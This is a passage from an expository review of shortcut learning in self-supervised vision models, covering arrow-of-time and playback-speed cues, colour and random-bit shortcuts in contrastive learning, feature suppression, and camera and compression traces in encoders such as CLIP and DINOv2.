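The result is convincing for this network, particularly because the shots offered few other cues. Even a moderately useful compression trace should have stood out. But optical flow may hide traces that a network could find in the pixels, so the experiment doesn't rule out an H.264 shortcut for networks that receive ordinary frames.

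Later papers have cited this work as evidence for the opposite conclusion. *No More Shortcuts* (Dave, Jenni and Shah, 2023) credits it with identifying "codec artifacts" as a shortcut in video, and Minderer and colleagues cite it for "compression artifacts". These phrases accurately describe the black borders, where compression did create a cue, but not the H.264 test.

### Training on cleaned videos

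Removing borders and camera movement left Wei and colleagues with only 147,000 of about 1.7 million Flickr videos (9%) and 58,000 of the 266,000 videos (22%) in Kinetics, a collection of clips of human actions. The network trained on the cleaned Flickr videos identified the direction of new Flickr clips 81% of the time, the same as people. The network trained on the cleaned Kinetics videos did so for 79% of new Kinetics clips, compared with 83% for people. The networks' heatmaps highlighted waterfalls, people walking, crawling babies and paper going through a shredder.

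The researchers then used these networks as a starting point for recognising the actions in UCF101. They either retrained only the last layer or fine-tuned every layer.

| Starting point | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 38.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet labels | 47.9% | 84.1% |
| Time direction, UCF101 | 58.6% | 86.3% |
| Time direction, Flickr | 57.2% | 84.1% |
| Time direction, Kinetics | 55.3% | 79.4% |

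When only the last layer was retrained, pretraining on the direction of time helped a great deal, whichever videos were used for it. The results after full fine-tuning were mixed. Wei and colleagues write that their method consistently beat both random weights and ImageNet pretraining, but the network pretrained on Flickr videos only tied with ImageNet, and the one pretrained on Kinetics was barely better than random weights. The best network was pretrained on videos from UCF101, the same collection used in the test.

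All three networks were trained on cleaned videos. Without a network trained on the original videos for comparison, the table can't show whether removing the cues improved the representation, or whether a larger uncleaned collection would have been just as good.

Researchers still test video models on whether they can tell if a video is playing forward or backward. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attached a small classifier to a frozen video encoder and got 88.8%, almost equal to the human score of 89.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model that accepts video, scored 59.9%. Their own model reached 98.1% after training on reversed videos. The training also raised its scores on two other tests of temporal understanding by up to 6.0 and 1.3 points.

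The model's improvement on other tests is evidence that it learned something about time, although accuracy so far above the human level might suggest a hidden cue. Human accuracy is also a weak standard for this task. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, cites an experiment in which people misjudged 39% of reversed clips but only 9% of forward ones. A model that lacks this bias towards "forwards" could be more accurate than people without relying on a hidden cue.

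### Countermeasures in SpeedNet

Changing a video's speed raises the same problems as reversing it. In *SpeedNet*, Benaim, Ephrat and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell normal videos from ones playing at twice the speed, which they made by dropping frames. They expected the network to rely on compression traces and other side effects of dropping frames, so they took three precautions. They resized each clip to a random size between 64 and 336 pixels across, which blurs compression traces. They varied the speeds, using 1 to 1.2 times for "normal" and 1.7 to 2.2 times for "fast". They also put the normal and fast versions of each clip in the same training batch, the group of examples used for one update of the network.

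They tested the network on new Kinetics videos and on Need for Speed, a separate collection filmed at 240 frames per second.

| Precautions | Kinetics | Need for Speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 57.4% |
| Random resizing | 90.0% | 57.7% |
| Resizing and varied speeds | 88.2% | 59.3% |
| All three | 75.6% | 73.6% |

The unprotected network scored very well on the kind of video it had trained on, but little better than guessing on the other kind. Pairing the two versions of each clip made by far the largest difference. This is somewhat puzzling, because a compression trace could still differ between the two versions. The network with all three precautions may have scored close to the best possible, because many clips show no movement, or movement that looks natural at either speed.

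Testing on a second collection showed that a shortcut existed without anyone having to identify what it was. This test takes little effort, but it would miss a cue that both collections share. It can also wrongly suggest a shortcut when the collections differ in their subjects, as Instagram and Flickr do.

### How far each method can be trusted

Researchers can use heatmaps without a theory about the cue, but heatmaps show only where the cue is. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, demonstrates this by adding a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top-left corner of every training photograph of a car, and to none of the photographs of cats. In test images with the square, a common type of heatmap peaked on it every time. In test images without the square, the heatmap still peaked in that corner 92% of the time. A researcher who did not know about the square would have been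 in much the same position as Lin and colleagues, looking at a bright spot over an apparently empty corner.

They at least had a suspicious location, whereas the combined trace of demosaicing and compression runs through the whole picture, so a heatmap might not single out any part of it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on planted cues and tested three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps. None was effective when the user did not know what to look for, especially when the cue was invisible, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to a cue the network was not using. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) add that most researchers inspect heatmaps one image at a time and assume that a person could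 see the cue.

Clustering helps with the last problem, because a zoom that seems unremarkable in one clip is easier to notice when fifty clips share it. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes methods that cluster the heatmaps themselves before showing them to a person. But that person still has to recognise what the members of a cluster have in common, and Lin and colleagues could not at first explain one of their clusters of faces. A shared property may also just accompany the real cue, which is why Wei and colleagues went on to stabilise the videos.

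Of these methods, only the commutativity argument can prove that a cue is absent. A network that fails to find a trace may have been too small or badly trained. But if the images were symmetric beforehand, no network can detect mirroring from a step that commutes with it. The proof covers only steps the researcher knows about and can describe exactly, and it cannot be used to predict whether a network will use a cue that does exist.

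Removing a cue and retraining the network measures how much it relied on that cue. In the H.264 experiment, it did not rely on the cue at all. To find out whether a cue harmed the representation, researchers also need a transfer test with and without it. Dave and colleagues ran one for a related task, in which a network has to find the video frames that are out of order. They suspected that the network could do this by watching one small spot for a sudden change. A network that received only a 32-by-32-pixel patch scored 78.2%, nearly as high as the 87.6% scored by one that received the whole frame.

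They then cropped every frame slightly differently, so that any spot changed abruptly from frame to frame even when the order was correct. The score from a patch fell to 26.1%, while the score from whole frames fell only to 84.1%. They combined this task with one about playback speed and trained linear classifiers on the frozen features to recognise actions. Cropping the frames separately raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.9% on UCF101 and from 55.6% to 58.7% on the smaller HMDB51.

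## Contrastive learning and the colours of an image

Dave and colleagues used random cropping to remove a shortcut. Contrastive learning, which succeeded the handcrafted puzzles, builds its whole training task from random changes like this. A program makes two altered copies of each photograph, and the encoder learns to match them. If the alterations leave the colours alone, the encoder can match the copies by colour and learn little else. Altering the colours too fixes this problem, but in theory an encoder can still minimise the loss while discarding a useful feature completely.

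### The InfoNCE loss

Contrastive methods commonly use a loss called InfoNCE. For one copy $x$ of a photograph, the encoder has to pick out the other copy, $x^+$, from a group that also contains copies of $m$ other photographs, known as negatives. The encoder's output for each copy is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1, which makes it a point on a sphere. To compare two outputs, the program multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. Identical outputs have a similarity of 1, and opposite ones have a similarity of −1. If $s^+$ is the similarity between $x$ and $x^+$, and $s_i^-$ is the similarity between $x$ and negative number $i$, the loss is

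$$\ell = -\ln\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{s_i^-/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the probability the encoder gives to the correct copy. The loss is therefore the same cross-entropy as in rotation prediction, with a choice among $m+1$ pictures instead of four angles. It falls when the two copies of one photograph become more similar or when the negatives become less similar to them. The temperature $\tau$ is a fixed number that sets how strongly the probabilities respond to differences in similarity.

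Suppose $x$ is a crop from a photograph of a dog on grass. The other crop has a similarity of 0.9 to it, and the two negatives, a football pitch and a beach, have similarities of 0.8 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1.8}+e^{1.6}+e^{0.2}} = -\ln\frac{6.05}{6.05+4.95+1.22} \approx 0.70.$$

The football pitch contributes 80% of the negatives' total and the beach 20%. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is 0.31 and the pitch contributes 99.9%, so training concentrates almost entirely on the negative hardest to tell apart from the dog.

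The formula contains only similarities. A similarity of 0.9 could mean that both crops show parts of a dog, or that both are mostly green.

### Matching crops by colour

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the method to which Minderer and colleagues applied their lens network. Each training step normally uses two copies of each of 4,096 photographs, so every copy has 8,190 negatives. The program makes each copy by cropping a random part of the photograph, between 8% and 100% of its area, and resizing it.

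Cropping alone produced poor features, although the network could match the cropped copies almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues suspected that the network was using colour histograms, which record how many pixels have each intensity. Most crops of one photograph have similar histograms, which usually differ from those of other photographs. A histogram doesn't record where the pixels are, so a network can match crops this way without recognising any shapes.

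The researchers addressed this by distorting the colours of each copy separately. They randomly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of 80% of the copies, and turned 20% into greyscale. They varied the strength of the distortion and trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to recognise ImageNet's categories. They also trained supervised networks with the same distortions.

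| Strength of colour distortion | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Full | 63.2% | 75.7% |

Stronger colour distortion helped SimCLR but slightly hurt the supervised networks. This supports the shortcut explanation, because if more varied colours made training images better in general, the supervised networks should have improved too. The supervised networks couldn't rely on matching colour histograms, since photographs in one category can have very different colours.

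The table understates the importance of colour distortion, because even the weakest setting includes some. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced a rival method called BYOL, reports that removing colour distortion from its own version of SimCLR lowered accuracy by 22.2 points. With cropping as the only alteration, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 40.3%.

As with jigsaws, doing better at the training task did not reliably produce better features. When Chen and colleagues varied the temperature in another experiment, the network trained at 0.05 matched copies correctly 90.5% of the time, and its features scored 59.7% on ImageNet. At 0.1, matching accuracy fell to 87.8%, but the features scored 64.4%. A network whose outputs were not scaled to length 1 had the highest matching accuracy, 92.1%, but its features scored only 57.0%.

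SimCLR's designers also had to prevent a shortcut that came from batch normalisation rather than from the images. Batch normalisation rescales features by the mean and spread of the examples a chip processes together. Both copies of a photograph went to the same chip, so their shared mean and spread could help the network match them. To prevent this, the designers calculated the mean and spread across all the chips.

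### Planted digits and random bits

The amount of information that a photograph's colours provide is hard to measure, so Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, added features that they could control. In one experiment, they laid nine copies of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset over each ImageNet photograph, and varied how many different digit images they used. With only a few, many photographs shared the same digit image, so it did little to tell them apart. As the number grew, SimCLR's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. Supervised training on the object labels was almost unaffected.

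They also placed two digits on a blank canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. They then trained linear classifiers to recognise a digit of each size on its own. These are the results for a temperature of 0.2:

| Width of second digit | First digit, supervised | First digit, SimCLR | Second digit, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
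| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 20.3% | 99.4% |

An untrained network scored about 16.5% on the small digit, so SimCLR learned almost nothing about it once the other digit was three times as wide. A temperature of 0.05 helped, but the small digit's score still fell to 39.9% when the other digit was at its largest. When all the digits were the same size, SimCLR still scored about 99% with eight on one canvas, so the number of objects was not the problem.

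In the third experiment, Chen, Luo and Li created a simple shortcut by giving each image a random number, written in binary, and adding one channel for each bit. Every pixel in a channel had the same value, and the augmentations did not change these channels, so both copies of an image carried the same number. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the picture completely. Other contrastive losses and larger batches did not prevent this.

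Fifteen bits are enough because they can represent 32,768 different numbers. In a batch of 512 images, the chance that any of the other 511 has the same number as a given image is about 1.6%. An encoder that reads the number can therefore match nearly every pair, and using the picture as well would hardly reduce the loss further. Repeated numbers are more common in a larger batch, but each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to keep them equally common. At 30 bits, the batch would have to contain about 17 million images.

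These experiments are worst cases, like the arrow that Minderer and colleagues added to photographs for rotation prediction. Both copies always contain the random number, whereas two crops of a real photograph have only roughly the same colours. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their images are not fully realistic, but the results show that a contrastive encoder can lose a plainly visible feature that a supervised network learns easily.

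### Two encoders with the same loss

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, asked whether such failures come from imperfect training or from the loss itself. They defined an encoder as suppressing a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. If it suppresses colour, for example, its outputs for red objects are spread over the sphere in the same way as those for blue objects, so nobody can infer the colour from an output. An encoder distinguishes a feature if its outputs for different values never overlap. Many encoders fall between these extremes.

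Their first proposition concerns the loss as the number of negatives grows without limit. Apart from terms that do not depend on the encoder $f$, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The first term is zero when both copies of a photograph have identical outputs. The second is lowest when the outputs for different photographs are spread evenly over the sphere.

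Suppose that each image has several independent features, such as colour and shape, and that each feature is a point on a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output, with all points equally likely. One encoder outputs only the colour point. It gives both copies of an image the same output, so the first term is zero. Its outputs are evenly spread because the colours are, so the second term is as low as possible. Another encoder outputs only the shape point and, by the same argument, also reaches the minimum loss. An encoder can therefore minimise the loss whether it suppresses shape or distinguishes it.

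So for any feature, some encoder that suppresses it and some encoder that distinguishes it both minimise the loss. This is worse than the rotation example, where a network that already used the invented mark could still reduce its loss a little by learning about objects. Here, an encoder that has learned colour is already at the minimum loss, so more training, a better optimiser or a larger network cannot make it learn shape by lowering the loss further. Which encoder training produces depends on other things, such as the network's design and which feature is easier to learn.

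The assumption that features are evenly spread is strong. If there were only ten colours, an encoder that used colour alone would have only ten different outputs. It could not cover the sphere evenly, and could lower its loss by also representing shape. The proposition therefore shows that the loss permits suppression in an idealised case, but not that such a tie occurs with real photographs. The random-bit experiment suggests that suppression does not require an exact tie, because training may never achieve the remaining gain if it is small enough.

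### Colour, shape and texture in 33 encoders

Robinson and colleagues looked for this conflict in Trifeature, a collection of 100,000 artificial images covering every combination of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They used SimCLR without colour distortion to train 33 encoders with different settings. They calculated each encoder's InfoNCE loss and trained linear classifiers to predict the three features.

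Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at predicting colour but worse at predicting shape and texture. The researchers found the same pattern in seven encoders trained on photographs with digits laid over them. The encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at recognising digits and worse at recognising objects.

Anyone who chose the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore have tended to get one that recognised shapes poorly. But the experiment compared encoders trained with different settings, including temperature, so it does not show that shape recognition gets worse as a single encoder trains for longer. The researchers also calculated every loss at a temperature of 0.5, which may have favoured encoders trained at about that temperature. Those encoders also relied most on colour.

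The researchers could partly control what the encoders learned by changing the settings. Lowering the temperature makes training concentrate on the most similar negatives, like the football pitch in the earlier example. The researchers also used a method that selects similar negatives. Both changes made the encoders represent shape and texture better and colour worse.

Their second proposition explains this trade-off. Under the same assumptions, if all the images an encoder has to tell apart have the same value of some feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. For example, if the encoder has to tell red objects only from other red objects, and blue objects only from other blue ones, the loss is lowest when the outputs for each colour cover the whole sphere evenly. The distribution of outputs is then the same for every colour, which is the definition of suppression.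 Choosing negatives of the same colour therefore makes the encoder learn shape, but it also means that keeping colour does not lower the loss.

### Implicit feature modification

To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification. Like the lens network, it uses an adversary to hide whatever the encoder currently relies on, but it alters the encoder's outputs instead of the image. The adversary moves the output for $x^+$ away from the output for $x$, and moves the negatives' outputs towards it. The most damaging change of size $\varepsilon$ simply subtracts $\varepsilon$ from $s^+$ and adds $\varepsilon$ to every $s_i^-$, so no extra network is necessary.

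In the dog example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 changes the similarities from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, this raises the loss from 0.70 to 0.93. The encoder trains on the average of the original and altered losses, so it can still use the features it has already learned.

On Trifeature, the method improved the prediction of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. The gains on ordinary photographs were small, with accuracy rising from 80.4% to 81.1% on a 100-category version of ImageNet and from 69.0% to 70.3% on CIFAR-100. On a set of lung scans, the largest improvement was in predicting how much air a patient can breathe out in one second, where the share of variation explained rose from 0.566 to 0.615. Some of the other gains on the scans were not statistically significant.

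The method doesn't remove the tie in the first proposition. It is equivalent to multiplying the negatives' total in the loss by $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$, which is about 1.5 in the example. As the number of negatives grows without limit, this adds the same constant, $2\varepsilon/\tau$, to the loss of every encoder, so the encoder that suppresses shape is still as good as the one that distinguishes it. With a finite number of negatives, the method makes the task harder, which may be why it helps in practice. Robinson and colleagues say that it is not suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts, and that it does not directly show which features the adversary has hidden.

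### Augmentations as a specification

Supporters of contrastive learning can reply that the loss does not have to identify the useful features on its own, because the augmentations help select them. Chen and colleagues describe augmentation as defining the prediction task. For example, distorting the colours of two copies of an image separately discourages the encoder from relying on colour.

The first proposition does not apply to this reply, because it assumes that two different photographs never produce the same altered copy. Converting photographs to greyscale can break that assumption, since a red car and a green car may come out identical. An encoder cannot recover the lost colour, so it cannot use colour to match the copies. The augmentations can therefore break the tie if somebody has identified the unwanted feature and knows how to alter it.

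Van Assel and colleagues showed how much depends on that choice by analysing linear models of data with useful components and irrelevant noise. With enough examples, a supervised model can learn to ignore the noise even if the augmentations are poorly chosen, because each label appears with many different samples of noise. A self-supervised model needs augmentations that vary the noise by more than a certain threshold, or it won't reach the right solution even with unlimited data. The proof covers only linear models, but the researchers found a similar pattern in deep networks trained on images with added fog. Including a little fog among the augmentations made the learned classes easier to separate.

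Each augmentation also has a drawback, because a feature that is irrelevant to one task may matter for another. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) applied SimCLR to images of the aurora. Colour distortion improved classification somewhat but made the features worse for clustering and other tasks, so the researchers left it out. Minderer and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they applied their lens network to SimCLR.

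SimCLR partly avoids this problem by applying the loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which researchers discard after training. The head can remove colour or orientation while the encoder below it keeps them. In a test where the augmentations included rotations, a classifier could identify the rotation 67.6% of the time from the encoder's representation, but only 25.6% from the head's output, where guessing gives 25%. An encoder can therefore keep features that the loss does not reward, although the small digits show that it does not do so reliably.

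Colour distortion alone cannot explain SimCLR's low score on Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species. SimCLR's frozen features scored 37.4%, while those of a supervised network scored 53.7%. Colour distortion could lower accuracy because colour matters for identifying birds, but the supervised network had trained with the same distortion, and BYOL, which uses essentially the same augmentations as SimCLR, scored 57.2%.

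Some contrastive tasks define which features matter without using augmentations. *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (2022) examines encoders that learn to match photographs with captions written by people. If only one photograph in a batch shows a kitten, the word "kitten" is enough to match it, and the encoders can ignore the rest of the caption. To counter this, the paper proposes that the caption's representation should contain enough information to reconstruct a general-purpose summary of the whole caption. Training the encoders to keep the reconstruction error below a set limit improved retrieval, but simply adding the error to the loss did not reduce feature suppression.

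### Do newer methods have the same problem?

Feature suppression is still an active research topic. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of contrastive learning on audio, treats it as established and describes several recent attempts to remove it by changing the loss or the choice of negatives. Many newer methods use no negatives, so the two propositions do not apply to them directly.

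BYOL is an early self-distillation method. *Bootstrap your own latent* argues that training an encoder to match its own slowly changing average encourages it to keep any information already in the average's output, even when colour alone would identify the photograph. BYOL is evidently less sensitive than SimCLR to this kind of shortcut, since removing colour distortion lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points, compared with 22.2 for SimCLR. But when Chen, Luo and Li tried BYOL in preliminary experiments with random bits, it also suffered from feature suppression.

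Reconstructing the image is another alternative, since an encoder that discards too much cannot fill in the missing parts. In the random-bit experiments, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct its input, was affected much less than the contrastive networks. However, reconstruction can favour whatever takes up most of the picture. Van Assel and colleagues tested encoders on ImageNet photographs with increasing amounts of blur, noise and pixelation. Between the mildest and most severe levels, the accuracy of a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden patches of an image, fell by an average of 25.1%, compared with 12.4% for BYOL and 10.5% for DINO, another self-distillation method.

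Fu, Dong and Meng (2025), in *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, argue that masked autoencoders also rely on texture. Their model scored 70.3% on ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and 12.6% on the same kinds of photographs repainted in other styles. The repainted images are hard even for a masked autoencoder trained on them, which scored only 26.2%. They also claim that long training made the network replace general features with shortcuts, but the evidence is weak, because its score on repainted images fell only from a peak of 13.2% to 12.6%, and they don't report how much scores vary between runs.

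Recent work has concentrated on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the representation of one part of an image or video from the representation of another. An encoder could make this trivial by giving every input the same representation, so designers add safeguards against such collapse. *LeJEPA* (2025) compares the design of these safeguards to "a game of Whac-A-Mole" and argues that an encoder can satisfy some of them while its representation is still degenerate.

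Even without a complete collapse, JEPAs trained on video tend to favour features that change slowly, because these are easy to predict. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) calls this an unsolved flaw. The researchers trained models to predict what would happen as a robot arm handled a cube, and laid a fixed pattern of noise over each video. A linear model could read the positions of the arm and the cube from the representation of a model trained on pixels without the noise, but could read neither when the noise was added. The noise had much the same effect as the random bits, because it stayed the same throughout each video but differed between videos. In a second model, the noise displaced the positions from the slowest features, but both positions could still be read from a larger set of features.

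*Predictive Closure* (2026) gives a general account of which features these encoders keep, and uses it to explain several earlier results. In one, a JEPA trained on the video game Pong represented the score, which changes slowly, and suppressed the ball. In another, an encoder represented a moving object better when the background changed at random from frame to frame than when it stayed fixed. A random background cannot be predicted, so the encoder leaves it out, much as an encoder trained with colour distortion learns to ignore colour. The same tendency can also remove important information. In a further experiment, where the training objective did not include reward, the encoder barely represented a randomly changing visual cue that determined which action would earn a reward.

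## Camera and compression traces in current image encoders

Researchers found the lens fringes and compression traces described so far in networks trained for one puzzle, mostly on a million or so images. Large general-purpose encoders, some trained on about two billion photographs, can also pick up such cues. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders and found that many of their representations reveal how a photograph was compressed and what kind of camera took it.

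### Predicting the camera from a representation

Eleven of the encoders are supervised and were trained on ImageNet's labels. Twelve are self-supervised and come from the DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3 families. The other 24 are contrastive vision-language encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained to match photographs with their captions. Ramos and colleagues kept all the encoders frozen.

Researchers tested encoders for traces of processing by altering ImageNet photographs in ways that are often hard to see. They saved each photograph at one of three JPEG quality settings, with the colour channels at full or reduced resolution, and trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output to identify which of the six combinations they had used. They ran similar tests for sharpening and resizing, with three levels of each. The best vision-language encoders exceeded 80% accuracy on all three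 tests, compared with chance levels of 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

Cameras are harder to test because people photograph different things with different cameras. A classifier could guess from a close view of a distant bird that the camera had a long lens. Ramos and colleagues therefore masked the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little for the encoders to recognise ImageNet's objects. They masked 90% in the conference version, but in the current version they first crop the pictures to the same size for every encoder and treat 95% as the equivalent level. They used Flickr photographs with recorded camera settings, and never put one photographer's pictures in both the training and test sets.

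A linear classifier could identify the camera's manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20% of the time with every vision-language encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right about 11% of the time. No self-supervised encoder passed 30%, although some did best at predicting other camera settings.

A linear classifier can detect a trace that has little effect on the representation as a whole. The researchers therefore also checked how often a photograph's ten nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar representations, came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not).

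| Encoder | Group | Neighbours from the same camera type |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Vision-language | 70.0% |
| SigLIP | Vision-language | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 | Self-supervised | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt | Supervised | 57.1% |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 54.1% |
| ViT | Supervised | 53.1% |

This test used whole photographs, so some of the agreement may come from what the photographs show. The CLIP encoder in the table also takes larger images than DINOv2 (336 pixels across instead of 224), which may preserve more of the fine detail that carries a trace. The groups overlap, since MoCo v3 scores almost the same as SigLIP and a supervised encoder has the lowest score.

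### When compression agrees or conflicts with the object

To test whether the traces do harm, Ramos and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by the labels of their ten nearest neighbours, and made compression either agree or conflict with the object's class. Suppose the test photograph shows a dog and has a JPEG quality of 75. In the agreeing version, all the other dog photographs also have a quality of 75, while photographs of other classes have 95. In the conflicting version, the other dog photographs have 95 and photographs of other classes have 75. If the representation depended only on the object, accuracy would be the same in both versions.

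Compression strongly affected many vision-language encoders and some supervised ones, and affected self-supervised encoders least. Sharpening and resizing had smaller effects. But these arrangements are extreme, because the researchers had to build a separate training set for every test photograph. When they assigned compression settings at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with uniform compression. So the trace seriously reduces accuracy only when it correlates with the classes. Unlike a linear classifier trained on labels, a nearest-neighbour classifier also cannot learn to give a trace little weight.

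The camera test is more natural because nobody altered the files. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. They used each photograph to search for its counterpart. Every encoder did worse when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query. An encoder with near-perfect retrieval could drop to ranking the counterpart first in fewer than 85% of searches. Vision-language encoders again showed the largest drops. Some differences between old and new cameras, such as in colour, may be visible to people, so hidden traces may not explain the whole effect.

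### Why self-supervised encoders are affected least

Ramos and colleagues suggest that heavy augmentation protects self-supervised encoders from picking up the faint patterns left by cameras and compression. Blurring disturbs these patterns, and so does the colour distortion used to prevent matching by colour. CLIP's training uses much lighter augmentation.

In an appendix, they tested this explanation by training a CLIP-style encoder on about 15 million captioned photographs, with and without the colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring used for DINOv2. They trained it once from scratch and once starting from an encoder already trained on two billion images. In both cases, these augmentations greatly reduced how well a classifier could predict the processing and how much the processing affected object recognition. Their effect on the camera traces was smaller and less consistent.

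The experiment shows that augmentation can weaken the traces, but it doesn't establish that augmentation explains the differences among the 47 encoders. SigLIP encodes less about compression than some other vision-language encoders, although it doesn't use heavy augmentation either. The supervised ConvNeXt and ViT encoders were trained on the same labelled dataset, yet ConvNeXt generally retained more traces. Ramos and colleagues write that they "cannot definitively pinpoint the source of the problem", partly because many training sets are private and retraining the models would be expensive.

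In *Invisible Shortcuts*, much of the same team (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) argue that encoders learn the traces because the camera and compression used for an image help predict its labels and captions. In a large captioned collection, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to have been taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

To test this, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of photographs compressed with their class's setting rather than a random one. As the share rose, the trained networks encoded more about compression, and compression interfered more with their recognition of objects. The networks also encoded more about resizing and the camera's manufacturer, which the researchers had not tied to the classes. When the settings were entirely random, a classifier could predict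 compression only slightly better than chance.

That last result may also be due to augmentation, since giving the photographs in each class random compression settings could teach a network to ignore compression. Another experiment by Stojnić and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They trained a network on computer-generated images, all saved at the same high quality so that compression could not reveal the class. A classifier could still identify JPEG settings from the network's representation 29.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They suggest that the image generator had reproduced traces from its own training photographs, but it is also possible that a network learns to ignore compression only if the compression varies during training.

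Self-supervised encoders train without labels, but camera and compression traces can still help them match two crops of one photograph, because both crops share a camera and a compression history. The random numbers helped in the same way in the experiments on contrastive learning. Self-supervised training does not guarantee clean representations. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) cites an earlier finding that encoders trained with DINO on tissue slides grouped the slides by medical centre. Centres stain and scan tissue differently, but they may also treat different patients.

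### Encoding a trace and relying on it

A successful linear classifier shows that a representation encodes a trace, but not that anything else computed from the representation depends on that trace. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting neural networks, points out that a representation can retain information from earlier processing that the network never uses again.

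Even if a linear classifier reads a piece of information poorly from a network's layers, the network may still use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a network trained to count shapes. The network divides an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch at every layer. In the final layers, a linear classifier was more than 90% accurate at reading the total count from a patch containing a shape, but replacing that patch's numbers with those from an image with a different count didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the classifier was much less accurate, yet the same replacement could change the answer.

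Language models show a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from a model's internal activity. Removing features that mattered to both the classifier and the model's own answers changed up to 27% of those answers, while removing the same number of features that mattered only to the classifier changed 6%.

By this standard, the masked-camera test shows only encoding. The tests with conflicting compression and paired cameras show reliance, because they change the trace and measure the effect on another task. Stojnić and colleagues measured both encoding and reliance for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. As remedies, they tried DINOv2's augmentations and a linear layer added to the trained network and optimized adversarially to hide the JPEG setting. Unlike the lens network of Minderer and colleagues, the adversarial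 training requires someone to name the trace and supply labels for it.

| Remedy | JPEG setting identified | Effect of compression on object accuracy | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 2.7 points | 78.2% |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 1.4 points | 77.3% |
| Linear layer | 31.2% | 0.8 points | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 points | 76.5% |

The third column shows the gap in accuracy between agreeing and conflicting compression. With both remedies, the JPEG setting could still be identified more accurately than by guessing, but it had almost no effect on object recognition. The linear layer left slightly more of the trace than augmentation did but reduced its effect further, so measuring only encoding would have ranked the two remedies in the wrong order.

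The remedies lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points in total, but augmentation raised the network's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet's objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. This gain may not come from removing camera traces, since training on greyscale images could easily help with sketches.

The traces help with some tasks. Networks that Stojnić and colleagues trained with compression strongly linked to class were better at detecting computer-generated images. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that its detection method works much less well with DINOv2 and DINOv3 than with CLIP, and suggests that the DINO models' training suppresses the fine detail the method needs. In medicine, the same traces can do harm that doesn't show up in an accuracy score. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a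 study in which researchers scanned the same tissue slides on different machines. The models ranked the cases about equally well across scanners, but the reliability of their predicted probabilities depended on the scanner.

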